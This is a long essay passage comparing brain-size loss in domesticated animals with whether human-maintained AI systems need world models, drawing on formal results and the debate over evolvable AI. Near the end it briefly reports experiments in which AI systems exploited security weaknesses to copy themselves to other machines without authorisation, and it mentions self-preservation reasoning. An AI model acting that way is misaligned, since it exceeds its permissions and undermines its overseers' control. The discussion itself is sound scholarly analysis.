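Lord and colleagues also objected that many studies used modern breeds, so the differences might have arisen through recent breeding rather than domestication. They added that hardly anyone had asked how much brain size would differ between two wild populations that had been separated for as long as domestic animals and their wild relatives.

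Data on cats help answer that last question. The 24% figure came from comparing domestic cats with a mixture of wildcats, but domestic cats descend from the African wildcat. Lesch, Kitchener and colleagues (2022), in *Cranial volume and palate length of cats*, measured 102 skulls, including some from hybrids of domestic cats and European wildcats. The table gives the braincase volume their statistical model predicts for a skull 80 millimetres long.

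| Cat | Braincase volume (cubic centimetres) | How much smaller the domestic cat's is |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic cat | 28.0 | (same) |
| African wildcat | 30.5 | 8% |
| Hybrid | 33.6 | 17% |
| European wildcat | 40.0 | 30% |

Domestic cats' braincases are only about 8% smaller than those of African wildcats. The two kinds of wildcat differ by 24%, although people keep neither. Wild species can therefore differ by as much as biologists used to attribute to domestication. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because only six of the 19 African wildcats measured belonged to the North African subspecies from which domestic cats descend.

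### Cattle and pigs

Cattle have a clear wild ancestor, the aurochs, which died out in the seventeenth century. In 2021, Balcarcel and colleagues compared the skulls of 13 aurochs with those of 317 cattle from 71 breeds. They estimated braincase volume from the outside of the skull and used muzzle width to correct for body size. On average, cattle had 25.6% less braincase volume than aurochs. The blog post *cattle aurochs and brain volume* (2021) gives the results for different types of cattle.

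| Type of cattle | Reduction compared with aurochs |
|---|---|
| Bullfighting cattle | 15.3% |
| Park cattle, such as the Chillingham herd | 18.2% |
| Most dairy and beef breeds | 24.9–30.6% |

These cattle differ in brain size, even though people maintain all of them to some extent. The researchers suggested that cattle with less human contact have larger brains. Breeders have also selected bullfighting cattle for aggression and dairy cattle for docility, and bullfighting cattle live on open ranges, where conditions vary more than in a shed. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but it suggests that how people keep and breed cattle affects their brains, and not just whether they keep them.

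The old studies found the largest reduction in pigs, 30% to 40%, but a newer estimate is about half that. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* (Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues, 2024) reports scans of 92 adult skulls from wild, captive, feral and domestic pigs. Mainland domestic pigs had 18% less braincase volume than hunted wild boars.

Cucchi and colleagues describe this difference as not statistically significant, but when they corrected for body size, traditional European breeds did differ significantly from wild boars. Berkshire pigs and small pigs from Corsica did not, though with only six Berkshires and seven Corsican pigs, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

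### Dogs and other canids

The evidence for a reduction in dogs is fairly strong. Garamszegi, Kubinyi and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of relative brain size in dogs*, combined 865 measurements from 159 breeds. According to Neuroscience News' *Urbanization Boosts Brain Size in Modern Dog Breeds*, wolves averaging 31 kilograms had an average brain volume of 131 cubic centimetres, while dogs of about the same weight had about 100. Because the weights match, the choice of scaling exponent can hardly affect this result. Lord and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which dogs of average size did not differ significantly from wolves. Both comparisons use living wolves because the wolves that dogs descend from are extinct.

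A reduction of this size may not be unusual for a wild animal either. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, asked whether the dog's relative brain size stands out among the canids, the family that includes wolves, foxes and jackals. The answer depended on what they assumed about the brain size of the dog's ancestor. The clearest exception was the raccoon dog, a wild canid whose brain is much smaller than its evolutionary relationships and body size would predict. It hibernates, so saving energy may explain its small brain.

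Garamszegi and colleagues found that the dog breeds least closely related to wolves, which are mostly modern ones, have larger relative brains than breeds closer to wolves. This is hard to explain if a protected life steadily shrinks dogs' brains, because the most intensively bred dogs should not then have the larger ones. Neuroscience News credited urban life in its headline, but the cause is still uncertain. The researchers found no connection with lifespan, litter size, skull shape or the work for which people bred the dogs.

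*Breed function and behaviour correlate with endocranial volume in domestic dogs* (2024) found, in contrast, that working dogs such as huskies had the smallest braincases for their body size, while toy dogs, which people keep mainly as companions, had the largest. The study used the skulls of 1,682 dogs from 172 breeds in the Natural History Museum in Bern. It also compared the skulls with breed scores for 14 behavioural traits (Live Science, *Smarter dogs have smaller brains, surprising study reveals*). Fearful, aggressive and attention-seeking breeds had relatively large brains, and highly trainable breeds had relatively small ones (Scimex, *Smart dogs, small brains*).

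Both studies count against the simplest version of the lost-task rule, which would predict larger brains in dogs with harder jobs. But body size may still be distorting the Bern results, since the researchers found that it still affected their measure of relative brain size. Toy dogs are the smallest dogs, and working breeds are often among the largest. If the correction for body size overestimates how large a big dog's brain should be, it would make toy breeds' brains look relatively large and working breeds' brains look relatively small.

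### Animals that went back to the wild

Feral animals descend from domestic ones but look after themselves. If being kept shrinks an animal's brain because it no longer needs a large one to survive, returning to the wild might reverse the change. American mink seem to be an example. Fur farmers have bred them for about a century, and escaped mink have lived wild in Poland since the late 1970s.

Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, compared 292 mink skulls. Relative to skull size, male farm mink had 23% less braincase volume than wild North American males, and female farm mink had 29% less than wild females. Feral mink had only 7% to 8% less than wild mink, so in little more than 40 generations they had apparently regained most of the volume that farm mink had lost.

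However, the feral males' braincases had almost exactly the same volume as those of the farm males. The difference was in the rest of the body, which is much larger in farm mink. Pohle and colleagues also divided braincase volume by the cube of skull length, which assumes that an animal twice as heavy should have a brain twice as large (a scaling exponent of 1). The table uses smaller exponents to recalculate their figures for males, assuming that body mass grows as the cube of skull length.

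| Scaling exponent | Farm males, compared with wild | Feral males, compared with wild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% smaller | 6% smaller |
| 0.6 | 10% smaller | 2% larger |
| 0.25 | 3% larger | 9% larger |

With an exponent of 0.25, the farm mink show no reduction, so the feral mink had none to reverse. This may also be why the 2009 study of mink found no reduction. The feral mink kept a large braincase while their bodies shrank, possibly because selection preserved it, but it did not grow over 40 generations in the wild.

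Studies of feral pigs give conflicting results. Feral pigs in northern Australia descend from pigs that settlers brought in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Cucchi and colleagues found that their braincases were 14% smaller than those of wild boars and did not differ significantly from those of domestic pigs. The researchers had expected the demands of life in the wild to have enlarged the pigs' brains. They suggest that hunger and drought favoured pigs with small brains, which use less energy. But on Sardinia, feral pigs have larger brains than domestic pigs. Having to fend for themselves evidently does not always give animals larger brains, especially when food is scarce.

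### Four possible causes

Relaxed selection is the explanation closest to the easy-supply rule. A pig in a sty has little need to avoid predators, find food or compete for mates, so a pig with a slightly worse brain may have just as many young. But new mutations are unlikely to have contributed much this way. If 1,000 genes affected only the brain, and mutation disabled each at a rate of one in a million per generation, a mutation that would eventually spread to the whole population would arise about once every 1,000 generations. Farm mink have had only about 100 generations. Relaxed selection could act faster on differences that already existed among the wild ancestors, but the average would fall a little and stop, as with Weismann's hawks.

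Selection for docility could work much faster, because people remove frightened or aggressive animals in every generation. Some biologists suggest that this selection favours animals with fewer or slower neural crest cells. In the embryo, these cells help form the face, coat pigment and the glands that release stress hormones, so changes in them might explain why domestic animals often have white patches as well as calm temperaments. But the connection with brain size is indirect, and Lesch and colleagues did not find the shorter snouts that this hypothesis predicts in cats.

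Breeding experiments are a better test of how docility affects the brain, because researchers can keep selected and unselected animals in the same conditions. Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known experiment in Siberia in 1959. Researchers bred one line of farm foxes for tameness, later bred another for aggression, and kept a third without selecting for either. Lord and colleagues have objected that the foxes were not wild at the start, since their ancestors had lived on fur farms for decades, but this matters less when comparing them with other farm foxes. In 2021, Erin Hecht and colleagues reported brain scans of all three lines. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than the unselected foxes in several of the same regions, so selection for either behaviour had changed the brain without shrinking it.

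*Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers bred junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, for ten generations for either low or high fear of people. The low-fear chicks had smaller brains relative to body size, but the difference disappeared after correcting for how brains scale with bodies. They were also better than the high-fear chicks at getting used to a frightening stimulus they had met before. Docility may still explain some of the difference between bullfighting and dairy cattle, but these experiments suggest that it does not reduce brain size in every species.

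Diet and energy are a third possible explanation. Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues (2022), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication*, propose that cats living near people ate more starch and evolved longer guts to digest it. Guts and brains both use a lot of energy, so cats with longer guts might have had less left for their brains. Guppies bred for larger brains did evolve shorter guts, but nobody has yet tested for the same trade-off by comparing domestic cats with wildcats. Breeders might also direct an animal's energy towards meat, milk or young, leaving less for the brain, but the evidence so far does not support this. Berkshire pigs, bred for meat, had braincases 12% larger than those of traditional breeds, although the difference was not significant, and dog breeds with large litters do not have smaller brains.

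Captivity could also affect the brain as an animal grows, without any evolution. Cucchi and colleagues tested this with 22 wild boars caught at six months old. They raised 12 in a large enclosure and ten in a stall of 100 square metres until they were 25 months old. The boars' braincases grew by a third during this time, so captivity could have stunted them. Instead, the captive boars ended up with braincases 6% larger than those of hunted boars, a difference that could be due to chance. Good food, toys and contact with keepers may have made up for the lack of freedom.

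Captivity does affect brain size in some other animals. *The endangered brain* reports that captive guppies and steelhead trout have smaller brains than wild ones, but that dunnarts, small Australian marsupials, had brains of normal size after two to seven generations in captivity. Upbringing is unlikely to be the main cause of dogs' smaller brains, because crosses between wolves and poodles show the pattern expected from inherited differences. *The Australian dingo* describes a study in which poodles' brains were about 23% lighter than wolves', and those of first-generation hybrids were about 16% lighter. In the next generation, brain weight varied widely, and about 30% of the animals had brains like those of a pure wolf or poodle.

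No single cause explains the loss of brain tissue in all the animals. Any of the four causes could operate when people supply food and shelter, but only relaxed selection implies that the lost tissue had become less useful.

### Senses and brain regions

Even a real reduction in brain size does not show what an animal has lost. In 1990 the zoologist Helmut Hemmer described domestication as a decline in environmental perception, and some of the evidence fits. *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* reports that regions for smell, sight and hearing are smaller in many domestic mammals and birds, but so are regions that control movement and emotion. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* points out that the balance between regions also changes differently in different animals. An animal with a smaller visual region might see less well, or it might still see well but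 do less with what it sees.

The size of a brain region can even be misleading about the sense it serves. Feral pigs on Sardinia have regained larger brains and a high density of nerve cells in the regions for smell, but Pohle and colleagues note that these pigs still do not make some of the proteins that wild boars use for smelling.

The domestic silk moth provides more direct evidence about sensing. People have bred it for about 5,000 years, and it can no longer survive without them. In 2014, Sonja Bisch-Knaden and colleagues compared its sense of smell with that of its wild ancestor. Domestic moths of both sexes responded more weakly to the smells of their surroundings, and females had fewer smell-sensing hairs on their antennae. But males detected the female's scent as well as wild males did. A domestic female no longer has to find a plant for her eggs, because she lays them wherever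 her keeper puts her, but a domestic male still has to recognise a mate. Like the laboratory worms that lost their receptors for crowding, the moths lost part of a sense but kept a part that was still useful.

Homing pigeons show that people can also preserve or strengthen an ability by giving animals a task. They have a larger hippocampus, which serves spatial memory, than other domestic pigeons. In 2008, Julia Cnotka and colleagues found that homing pigeons that had flown and raced, and so had to find their way home, had a larger hippocampus than those that had stayed in the loft, though both groups had food and shelter.

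### What dogs and wolves can work out

Behaviour is better evidence than brain size about an animal's model of its environment. In 2015, Monique Udell gave dogs and hand-raised wolves two minutes to open a box of food. Eight of the ten wolves succeeded, but hardly any of the dogs did. The dogs spent more time looking at the person nearby, so they may have understood the box but lacked persistence, or learned to leave closed containers alone.

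In 2017, Michelle Lampe and colleagues used a task that should depend less on persistence. They hid food in one of two containers and shook them, so that the animals could infer the food's location from the noise. The wolves could do this, but dogs raised in the same way could not. The dogs could presumably hear the rattle but did not use it to find the food, which is some of the best evidence that dogs have lost part of a model of how the physical world works. However, the study tested only a small group of animals and one kind of inference.

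Dogs also have abilities that wolves lack or develop less easily. In 2021, Hannah Salomons and colleagues tested whether puppies would follow a person's gesture to hidden food. Of 31 dog puppies, 17 did better than chance. None of the 26 wolf puppies did, although they had spent far more time with people. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control. Lampe's adult wolves could follow such gestures, so wolves may be able to learn the skill later. A dog that follows a pointing hand to hidden food needs at least a simple model of what people's gestures predict.

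Brain size would not have predicted this pattern, and it is unclear whether relative or absolute size matters more. *Absolute brain size predicts dog breed differences in executive function* (2019) found that breeds with heavier brains did better on tests of short-term memory and self-control, but that results for other abilities varied widely. By absolute size, a husky has an advantage over a chihuahua, even if the chihuahua's brain is larger relative to its body.

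Researchers have begun to compare the connections within dogs' brains. They often divide dogs into modern breeds, which people have selected intensively over about the past 200 years, and premodern dogs, such as village dogs and New Guinea singing dogs. Barton, Smaers and colleagues explain in *Brain–Behavior Differences in Premodern and Modern Lineages of Domestic Dogs* (2025) that premodern dogs keep more ancestral traits, so comparing them with modern breeds can help separate the effects of recent breeding from those of earlier domestication. Mélina Cordeau, Sophie Barton and Hecht used scans of 108 dogs to trace the fibres between brain regions, in a study described in Harvard FAS's *How a little nurture, a little nature shaped your dog's brain* (2026).

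Modern breeds differed in networks that combine sounds with attention, decisions and action, and their brains differed more between the left and right sides. They also had a larger version of a pathway whose size predicts how many words a dog can respond to. Breeders fed and protected these dogs, but also selected many of them for work that depended on human signals. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that animals generally decline when others feed and protect them, although a larger pathway does not by itself show that a dog understands people better.

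Cordeau and colleagues also compared trained service dogs with dogs that had left the training programme and become pets. The word pathway was stronger on the left side in the service dogs and on the right side in the pets. Training may have caused the difference, or the dogs that left may already have had different brains, which could be one reason they left. Scans of the same dogs before and after training would help show which.

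## The prediction applied to AI, 2024 to 2026

Service dogs and AI assistants both depend on people for upkeep, and people keep both because they are useful. But some writers think a dog, because it is alive, has a connection to the world that no AI system has. Their arguments are the closest published ones to the converse claim that a system people maintain does not need, or cannot have, a rich model of its surroundings.

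### Published versions of the claim

Jaeger starts from autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually makes its own parts. A cell makes enzymes, which make the rest of the cell, including new enzymes. Its basic goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. People supply an algorithm's goals and surroundings, so Jaeger concludes that it exists in a "small world", where everything already has a precise definition. An organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and it has to work out for itself which problems matter.

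Pezzulo puts more weight on action. In a summary of the paper, Bownds (2024) notes that generative AI and the theory Pezzulo applies to animals both involve generative models. But an animal uses its model to control what happens to its body, which ties the model to the world. Pezzulo considers this essential for genuine understanding. A robot could also test its model by acting and observing the results, even if technicians changed its batteries and repaired its joints.

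Two related lines of work make different claims. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, but he distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so a system might model the world well without feeling anything. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used the term "mortal computation" for software that works only on the hardware that learned it and dies with it. He was mainly interested in saving energy. In 2023 Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston connected the idea to organisms, which must preserve the bodies that do their computing.

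*Self-Concern Across Scales* comes close to the converse but does not accept it. It notes that uncertainty has existential consequences for organisms, whereas AI agents neither age nor die, but adds that basing intelligence on adaptation places no biological requirements on AI.

None of these writers states the converse in full. A full version would need steps like these:

1. An organism needs an environmental model because it has to anticipate threats to its existence.
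2. People protect an AI system from such threats.
3. Nothing else about the system's work or training creates a comparable need for a model.
4. A system that does not need a model will not develop one, or will lose the one it has.

Step 3 is the weakest, because a job can require a model even when survival does not. A weather forecaster who lives in a warm house still has to model the weather to do the job.

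Jaeger and Pezzulo argue, without relying on these steps, that a system with no life to sustain lacks the capacity for a real model of the world, however useful one would be. Kept organisms provide little evidence about that argument, because a pig in a sty still builds and repairs its own body and so is as autopoietic as a wild boar. If pigs have lost part of their ancestors' model of the world, Jaeger's argument does not explain why.

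### What Conant and Ashby proved

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby gave a famous mathematical version of the idea that control requires a model in their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. For example, the weather may be cold, mild or hot, and a caretaker can turn on the heating, do nothing or turn on the air conditioning, which together determine the temperature indoors. They called a regulator good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy.

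Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. For example, if a caretaker who regulates indoor temperature responded to cold weather in two different ways, the temperature would either become less predictable or stay just as predictable, in which case the variation would be pointless. The simplest of the best caretakers therefore follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby counted this rule as a model of the weather.

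That is a very weak kind of model, because the rule does not help the caretaker predict tomorrow's weather. As *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out, it might not even distinguish one kind of weather from another. In a deep cellar that stays at 12°C all year, the best rule is always to do nothing, and a caretaker who followed it would still count as a model of the weather. Virgo and colleagues add that the theorem does not cover good regulators that are needlessly complicated.

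### The free energy principle

Friston's free energy principle concerns systems that persist. A fish is nearly always in water, so being in water is unsurprising for it. The surprise of sensations s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the fish has those sensations. A fish on a riverbank has very surprising sensations and will soon die. Anything that persists must therefore keep its surprise low on average.

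Calculating surprise directly would mean considering every possible cause of a sensation, which is usually impractical. Friston uses a quantity called free energy instead:

F = −ln p(s) + D.

D measures how far the system's guess about the causes of its sensations is from the best possible guess. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The fish can reduce free energy by improving its guess, which lowers D, or by acting to get less surprising sensations, for example by swimming back to deep water. This idea is called active inference when applied to behaviour. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024) review it in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*.

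According to the principle, if a system persists and has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, its internal states behave as if they held beliefs about what is outside. This makes the principle a poor basis for the converse, because if persistence is enough for a system to count as having a model, it does not matter whether the system maintains itself or is maintained by others. A zoo animal persists as well as a wild one, and so does a server in an air-conditioned building.

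### Information that helps a system survive

In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a measure that is more useful for the converse, because it separates the information that helps a system persist from the other information it has.

They start with all the information a system has about its surroundings. They then imagine scrambling it, so that the system is as orderly as before but its internal state no longer matches its surroundings, and compare how well the scrambled and original systems persist. By scrambling only part of the information at a time, they look for the smallest amount that would keep the system as viable as it was, which they call semantic information. They usually measure viability by how low the system's entropy stays, but survival is easier to picture.

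Suppose a squirrel has buried its nuts on either the north or the south side of a wood and remembers which. If both sides were equally likely, the squirrel has one bit of information about where the nuts are. It has a 90% chance of surviving the winter if it looks on the right side and a 10% chance if it looks on the wrong one. With a scrambled memory, it would look on the right side only half the time, so its chance of surviving would fall to 50%. Now suppose people catch the squirrel and feed it in a zoo. It still has one bit of information about where the nuts are, but that information no longer affects its chance of surviving.

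In the short term, a chatbot is like the zoo squirrel. If someone scrambled the chatbot's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, its server would still have power an hour later. This is the clearest way in which maintenance removes the need for a model of the world. But users would soon complain, and the company would replace the chatbot. Over a year, its survival depends heavily on its information about the world, because people keep it for what it can do.

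Even over an hour, the measure shows only that the chatbot's information does not help it persist. The chatbot may still have the information, just as the zoo squirrel remembers its nuts.

### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, a system can very easily count as having a model, and even a doorstop has beliefs. Suppose a room warms by one degree an hour with the heater on and cools by one degree an hour with it off. A thermostat switches the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. Once this cycle is running, only a few combinations occur.

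| Heater | Possible room temperatures |
|---|---|
| On | 19°C or 20°C |
| Off | 20°C or 21°C |

An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C. An hour of heating would then bring it to 20°C or 21°C. The heater stays on if the thermometer reads 20°C and goes off if it reads 21°C. Either way, the resulting setting matches a belief that includes the true temperature, so the beliefs change as a reasonable person's would.

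The same method works for other regulators. For each internal state, the observer lists the surroundings that can occur with it. The proof applies to systems that change in steps and involve no chance. The observer also has to choose where the system ends and what its goal is.

The theorem does not show that any particular system has a rich model. For that, we need to know how demanding its task is.

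### A model from competence

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it can achieve enough different goals that each take many steps. In their proof, they do not mention what the agent needs to keep existing.

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" has many meanings, and some people apply it even to a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as a model that gives the approximate probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. Anyone with these probabilities could simulate the environment.

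The researchers recover the probabilities by, in effect, offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot tries a stiff door handle 100 times and can choose one of two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If the handle works 30% of the time, a perfect robot will choose "more than r" when r is below 30 and "at most r" once r reaches 30. An observer who raises r one step at a time can therefore learn that the handle works about 30% of the time, even if the robot does not store that number in any obvious place.

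Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let P be the true probability, n the largest number of sub-goals the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table gives this limit in percentage points for an event with a true probability of 50%.

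| Shortfall from the best possible agent | 11 sub-goals | 101 sub-goals | 1,001 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| 50% | 32 | 10 | 3 |
| 90% | 71 | 22 | 7 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have a fairly accurate model if it can do this with very long sequences of sub-goals. With short sequences, the limit on the model's error may be too loose to be informative. The limit can also be too loose for rare events. If an agent succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent with 101 sub-goals, its estimate of a 1% probability could still be off by 1.5 percentage points, so it could treat the event as impossible.

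Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals do not need a model of this kind. For example, an agent choosing between two levers has to know which one works more often, but not how often either one works.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the whole state, and that the agent does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the last two assumptions and extends the result to less general agents, although the recovered model is less accurate for agents that act randomly. The original theorem also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes death and all other irreversible changes, so the theorem has little bearing on dangers that an organism has to avoid the first time.

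Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The proof shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan or knows what causes what. An agent might achieve its goals knowing only that low barometer readings and storms occur together, but it would go wrong if someone tampered with the barometer. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

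Even with these limits, the theorem is a serious problem for step 3 of the converse. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have needed models because the risk of death kept them from trying repeatedly. On this view, competence requires the model, and staying alive is one reason to become competent. Training can make an AI system competent without putting its existence at risk.

### What people keep AI systems for

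Kept organisms mostly retained the abilities their remaining tasks required, so the first step with an AI system is to identify the tasks it is kept for. People keep a general chatbot because it answers questions, writes programs and carries out long instructions. These tasks concern the world outside the data centre, and many take several steps.

People have taken over the system's upkeep. A chatbot does not have to notice that its chips are overheating or that the electricity bill is unpaid. The lost-task rule therefore predicts that it will track its own hardware poorly, unless someone gives it that job. This prediction is much narrower than the converse. A program that sorts screws by length may also need hardly any model of the world, but that is because sorting screws is easy. The task would be just as easy if the program had to pay for its own electricity.

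Varied conditions make information more valuable, as the plants in wet and dry years showed. An organism's living conditions also determine which genes its descendants inherit, but ordinary use does not usually change an AI system's weights. A chatbot that gets the same question a thousand times a day does not lose the ability to answer others. The variety in its training shapes its weights, and developers can keep that variety high even if users keep asking similar questions.

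Developers can also reduce this variety. If they train a general model further on only one shop's refund requests, its situation becomes more like that of a bacterium that has moved into an insect. The further training then threatens the model's other abilities more than the maintenance does.

### Mutation, cost and repair

*Buchnera* loses genes that selection does not protect because mutations keep arising. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich ask what would correspond to mutation in AI. They cite an estimate that cells with nuclei make at most about one lasting error for every ten billion bases of DNA they copy. That is still up to one error for every three copies of a human genome. Computers make copying errors too, but a developer can compare a copied file with the original and discard the copy if a single bit is wrong. Stored weights therefore do not decay by themselves,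 however long the model's abilities go unused.

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve performance on the training data, rather than changing them at random. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so an adjustment that helps one may damage another. Such damage is more like the loss of a trait as a side effect than like neutral decay.

Many developers also use a setting called weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step unless the data push them back. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that the data never affected would shrink by half in about 69,000 steps. A further 5,000 steps of training would shrink it by only 5%. This is a little like the steady loss of unprotected DNA in *Buchnera*, but it stops when training stops.

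An unused ability in an AI system also uses fewer resources than an unused eye in a fish. In the simplest kind of language model, the computer does about the same amount of work for each word whatever the model has learned, so forgetting how tides work would save no electricity. But abilities compete for a limited number of weights, and companies save money by replacing a large model with a small one. This pressure to shrink is closer to streamlining in ocean bacteria than to decay in endosymbionts. Whether the small model keeps its knowledge of tides will depend partly on whether engineers test for it.

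Abilities can also disappear by chance. If a company uses a few tests to pick its next model from five candidates, the one it picks may happen to be bad at something the tests didn't cover. Genetic drift can remove a useful gene from a small herd in much the same way.

The biggest difference may be that developers can reverse a loss. *Buchnera* has almost no way to regain a lost gene, whereas a developer can return to a saved version of the model, much as Lenski's team can revive frozen ancestors of its bacteria, or train the model on the old data again. Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI developers share improvements across lineages, as bacteria do when they exchange genes. Muller's ratchet should therefore have little effect on AI, unless developers delete old versions or fail to notice what new ones have lost.

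### AI as a domesticated kind

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are thoroughly domesticated by this standard. People decided which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not make varied copies of itself that competed to become GPT-5. Most house cats are less domesticated than AI systems by the same standard, because they choose their own mates.

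Boudry and Friederich use the comparison to answer Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. They reply that the result depends on who does the selecting and what they want. Domestication does not guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced vicious dogs and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system's model of the world. Boudry and Friederich observe that a chess program has no model of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. They report a widespread expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that understand these things, because they will be more powerful. If so, developers, as the keepers, will be selecting for better models of the world. Homing pigeons are a better comparison here than pigs, because people kept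 the pigeons for an ability that depends on knowing where they are and kept pigs for meat.

The comparison works less well for inheritance. A puppy inherits almost all its genes from its parents, but developers may train a new AI system from random weights and reuse only the data and methods of the old one. Such a system has no inherited model to lose and must learn its own.

### The exchange over evolvable AI

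In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, available in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without them.

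*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that domestic animals give false reassurance even about breeder scenarios. It says breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas developers will probably select AI for cognitive capacity. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess computers for greater cognitive capacity for decades without making them harder to control.

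The two sides disagree about control, but both expect people to select AI for cognitive ability, which contradicts step 3 of the converse. The chess computer also illustrates what such selection can produce. It predicts the consequences of its moves far ahead, although people supply its power and it has no need to win. Its model is excellent but covers only a chessboard because its task is chess.

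An ecosystem scenario might better support the converse. Boudry describes Tierra, a digital world created by the biologist Thomas Ray around 1990, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started with an ancestor 80 instructions long, and parasites about 45 instructions long soon evolved. They had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. The loss was an advantage because shorter programs took less time to copy. If AI systems ever competed in this way, they too might lose whatever others could do for them. But people supplied electricity to hosts and parasites alike, so human maintenance does not explain why only the parasites lost those instructions.

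In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepted that this is probably true but pointed out that animal breeders relied on outward behaviour for millennia. This matters for whether AI systems model the world, because people can select only for what their tests detect. If the tests require only a good next step, a system may pass without a model of how the world changes. Tests with long and varied goals are harder to pass without one.

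Boudry also argues that AI systems want only what people have programmed them to want, and agrees with the researcher Eric Drexler that selection acts on parameters and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Even if this is right, a system can know a great deal without wanting anything. An AI system may also have a reason to model its own upkeep, because it may have to anticipate a power cut to finish a long task. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry doubts that such reasoning would produce a general drive for self-preservation, but a system could plan around a power cut without one.

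Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves to other machines without authorisation. This requires a fairly good working knowledge of computers and networks. Because people trained and maintained these systems, the systems acquired some of the knowledge they would need to survive alone before their survival depended on it.

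## What AI systems keep and lose, 2025 to 2026

People power, repair and copy all current AI systems. If a system that people maintain doesn't need to model the world, these systems should model it poorly. Researchers can test whether they do, but they cannot isolate the effect of maintenance, because nobody has trained two identical networks and made only one of them keep itself running. Researchers can vary what a network has to predict, what input it receives and what something else supplies for it, but people maintain the network in every case.

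### Keeping track of a story

If a box holds only a key and someone takes the key out, a reader knows the box is empty without being told. This takes a simple model of how objects move. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested whether language models can do something similar. They generated short stories in which up to four objects moved among up to four places, then asked where one object had ended up.

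An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right place a higher probability than the wrong ones. In Pythia, a family of open models, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion. People who chose from a list of places were right 79.3% of the time, and a Pythia model with 410 million weights did about as well. Two models with roughly 70 billion weights made hardly any mistakes, however many objects moved. People had only 40 seconds to read each story, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. The models did just as well when the objects had made-up names, so they weren't relying on associations such as milk with fridges.

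A correct answer does not show that a model kept an up-to-date picture of the scene. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes, simple programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to study a task in which objects move between boxes. A probe could not recover the location of every object as the text went along, but it could recover the contents of the box that a question asked about. The models seem to gather the relevant facts when the question arrives rather than update every object's location as they read.

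Even when a probe finds information in a model, the model may not use it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open models on counting items in a list, and a probe could read the running count from each of them. But changing the part of the internal activity that the probe read did not change the models' answers. Copying the whole final internal state from one prompt to another did transfer the answer, so that state contained the count the model used, in a form the probe had missed. The same models lost track of objects that changed places three or more times, although they could still report the latest swap.

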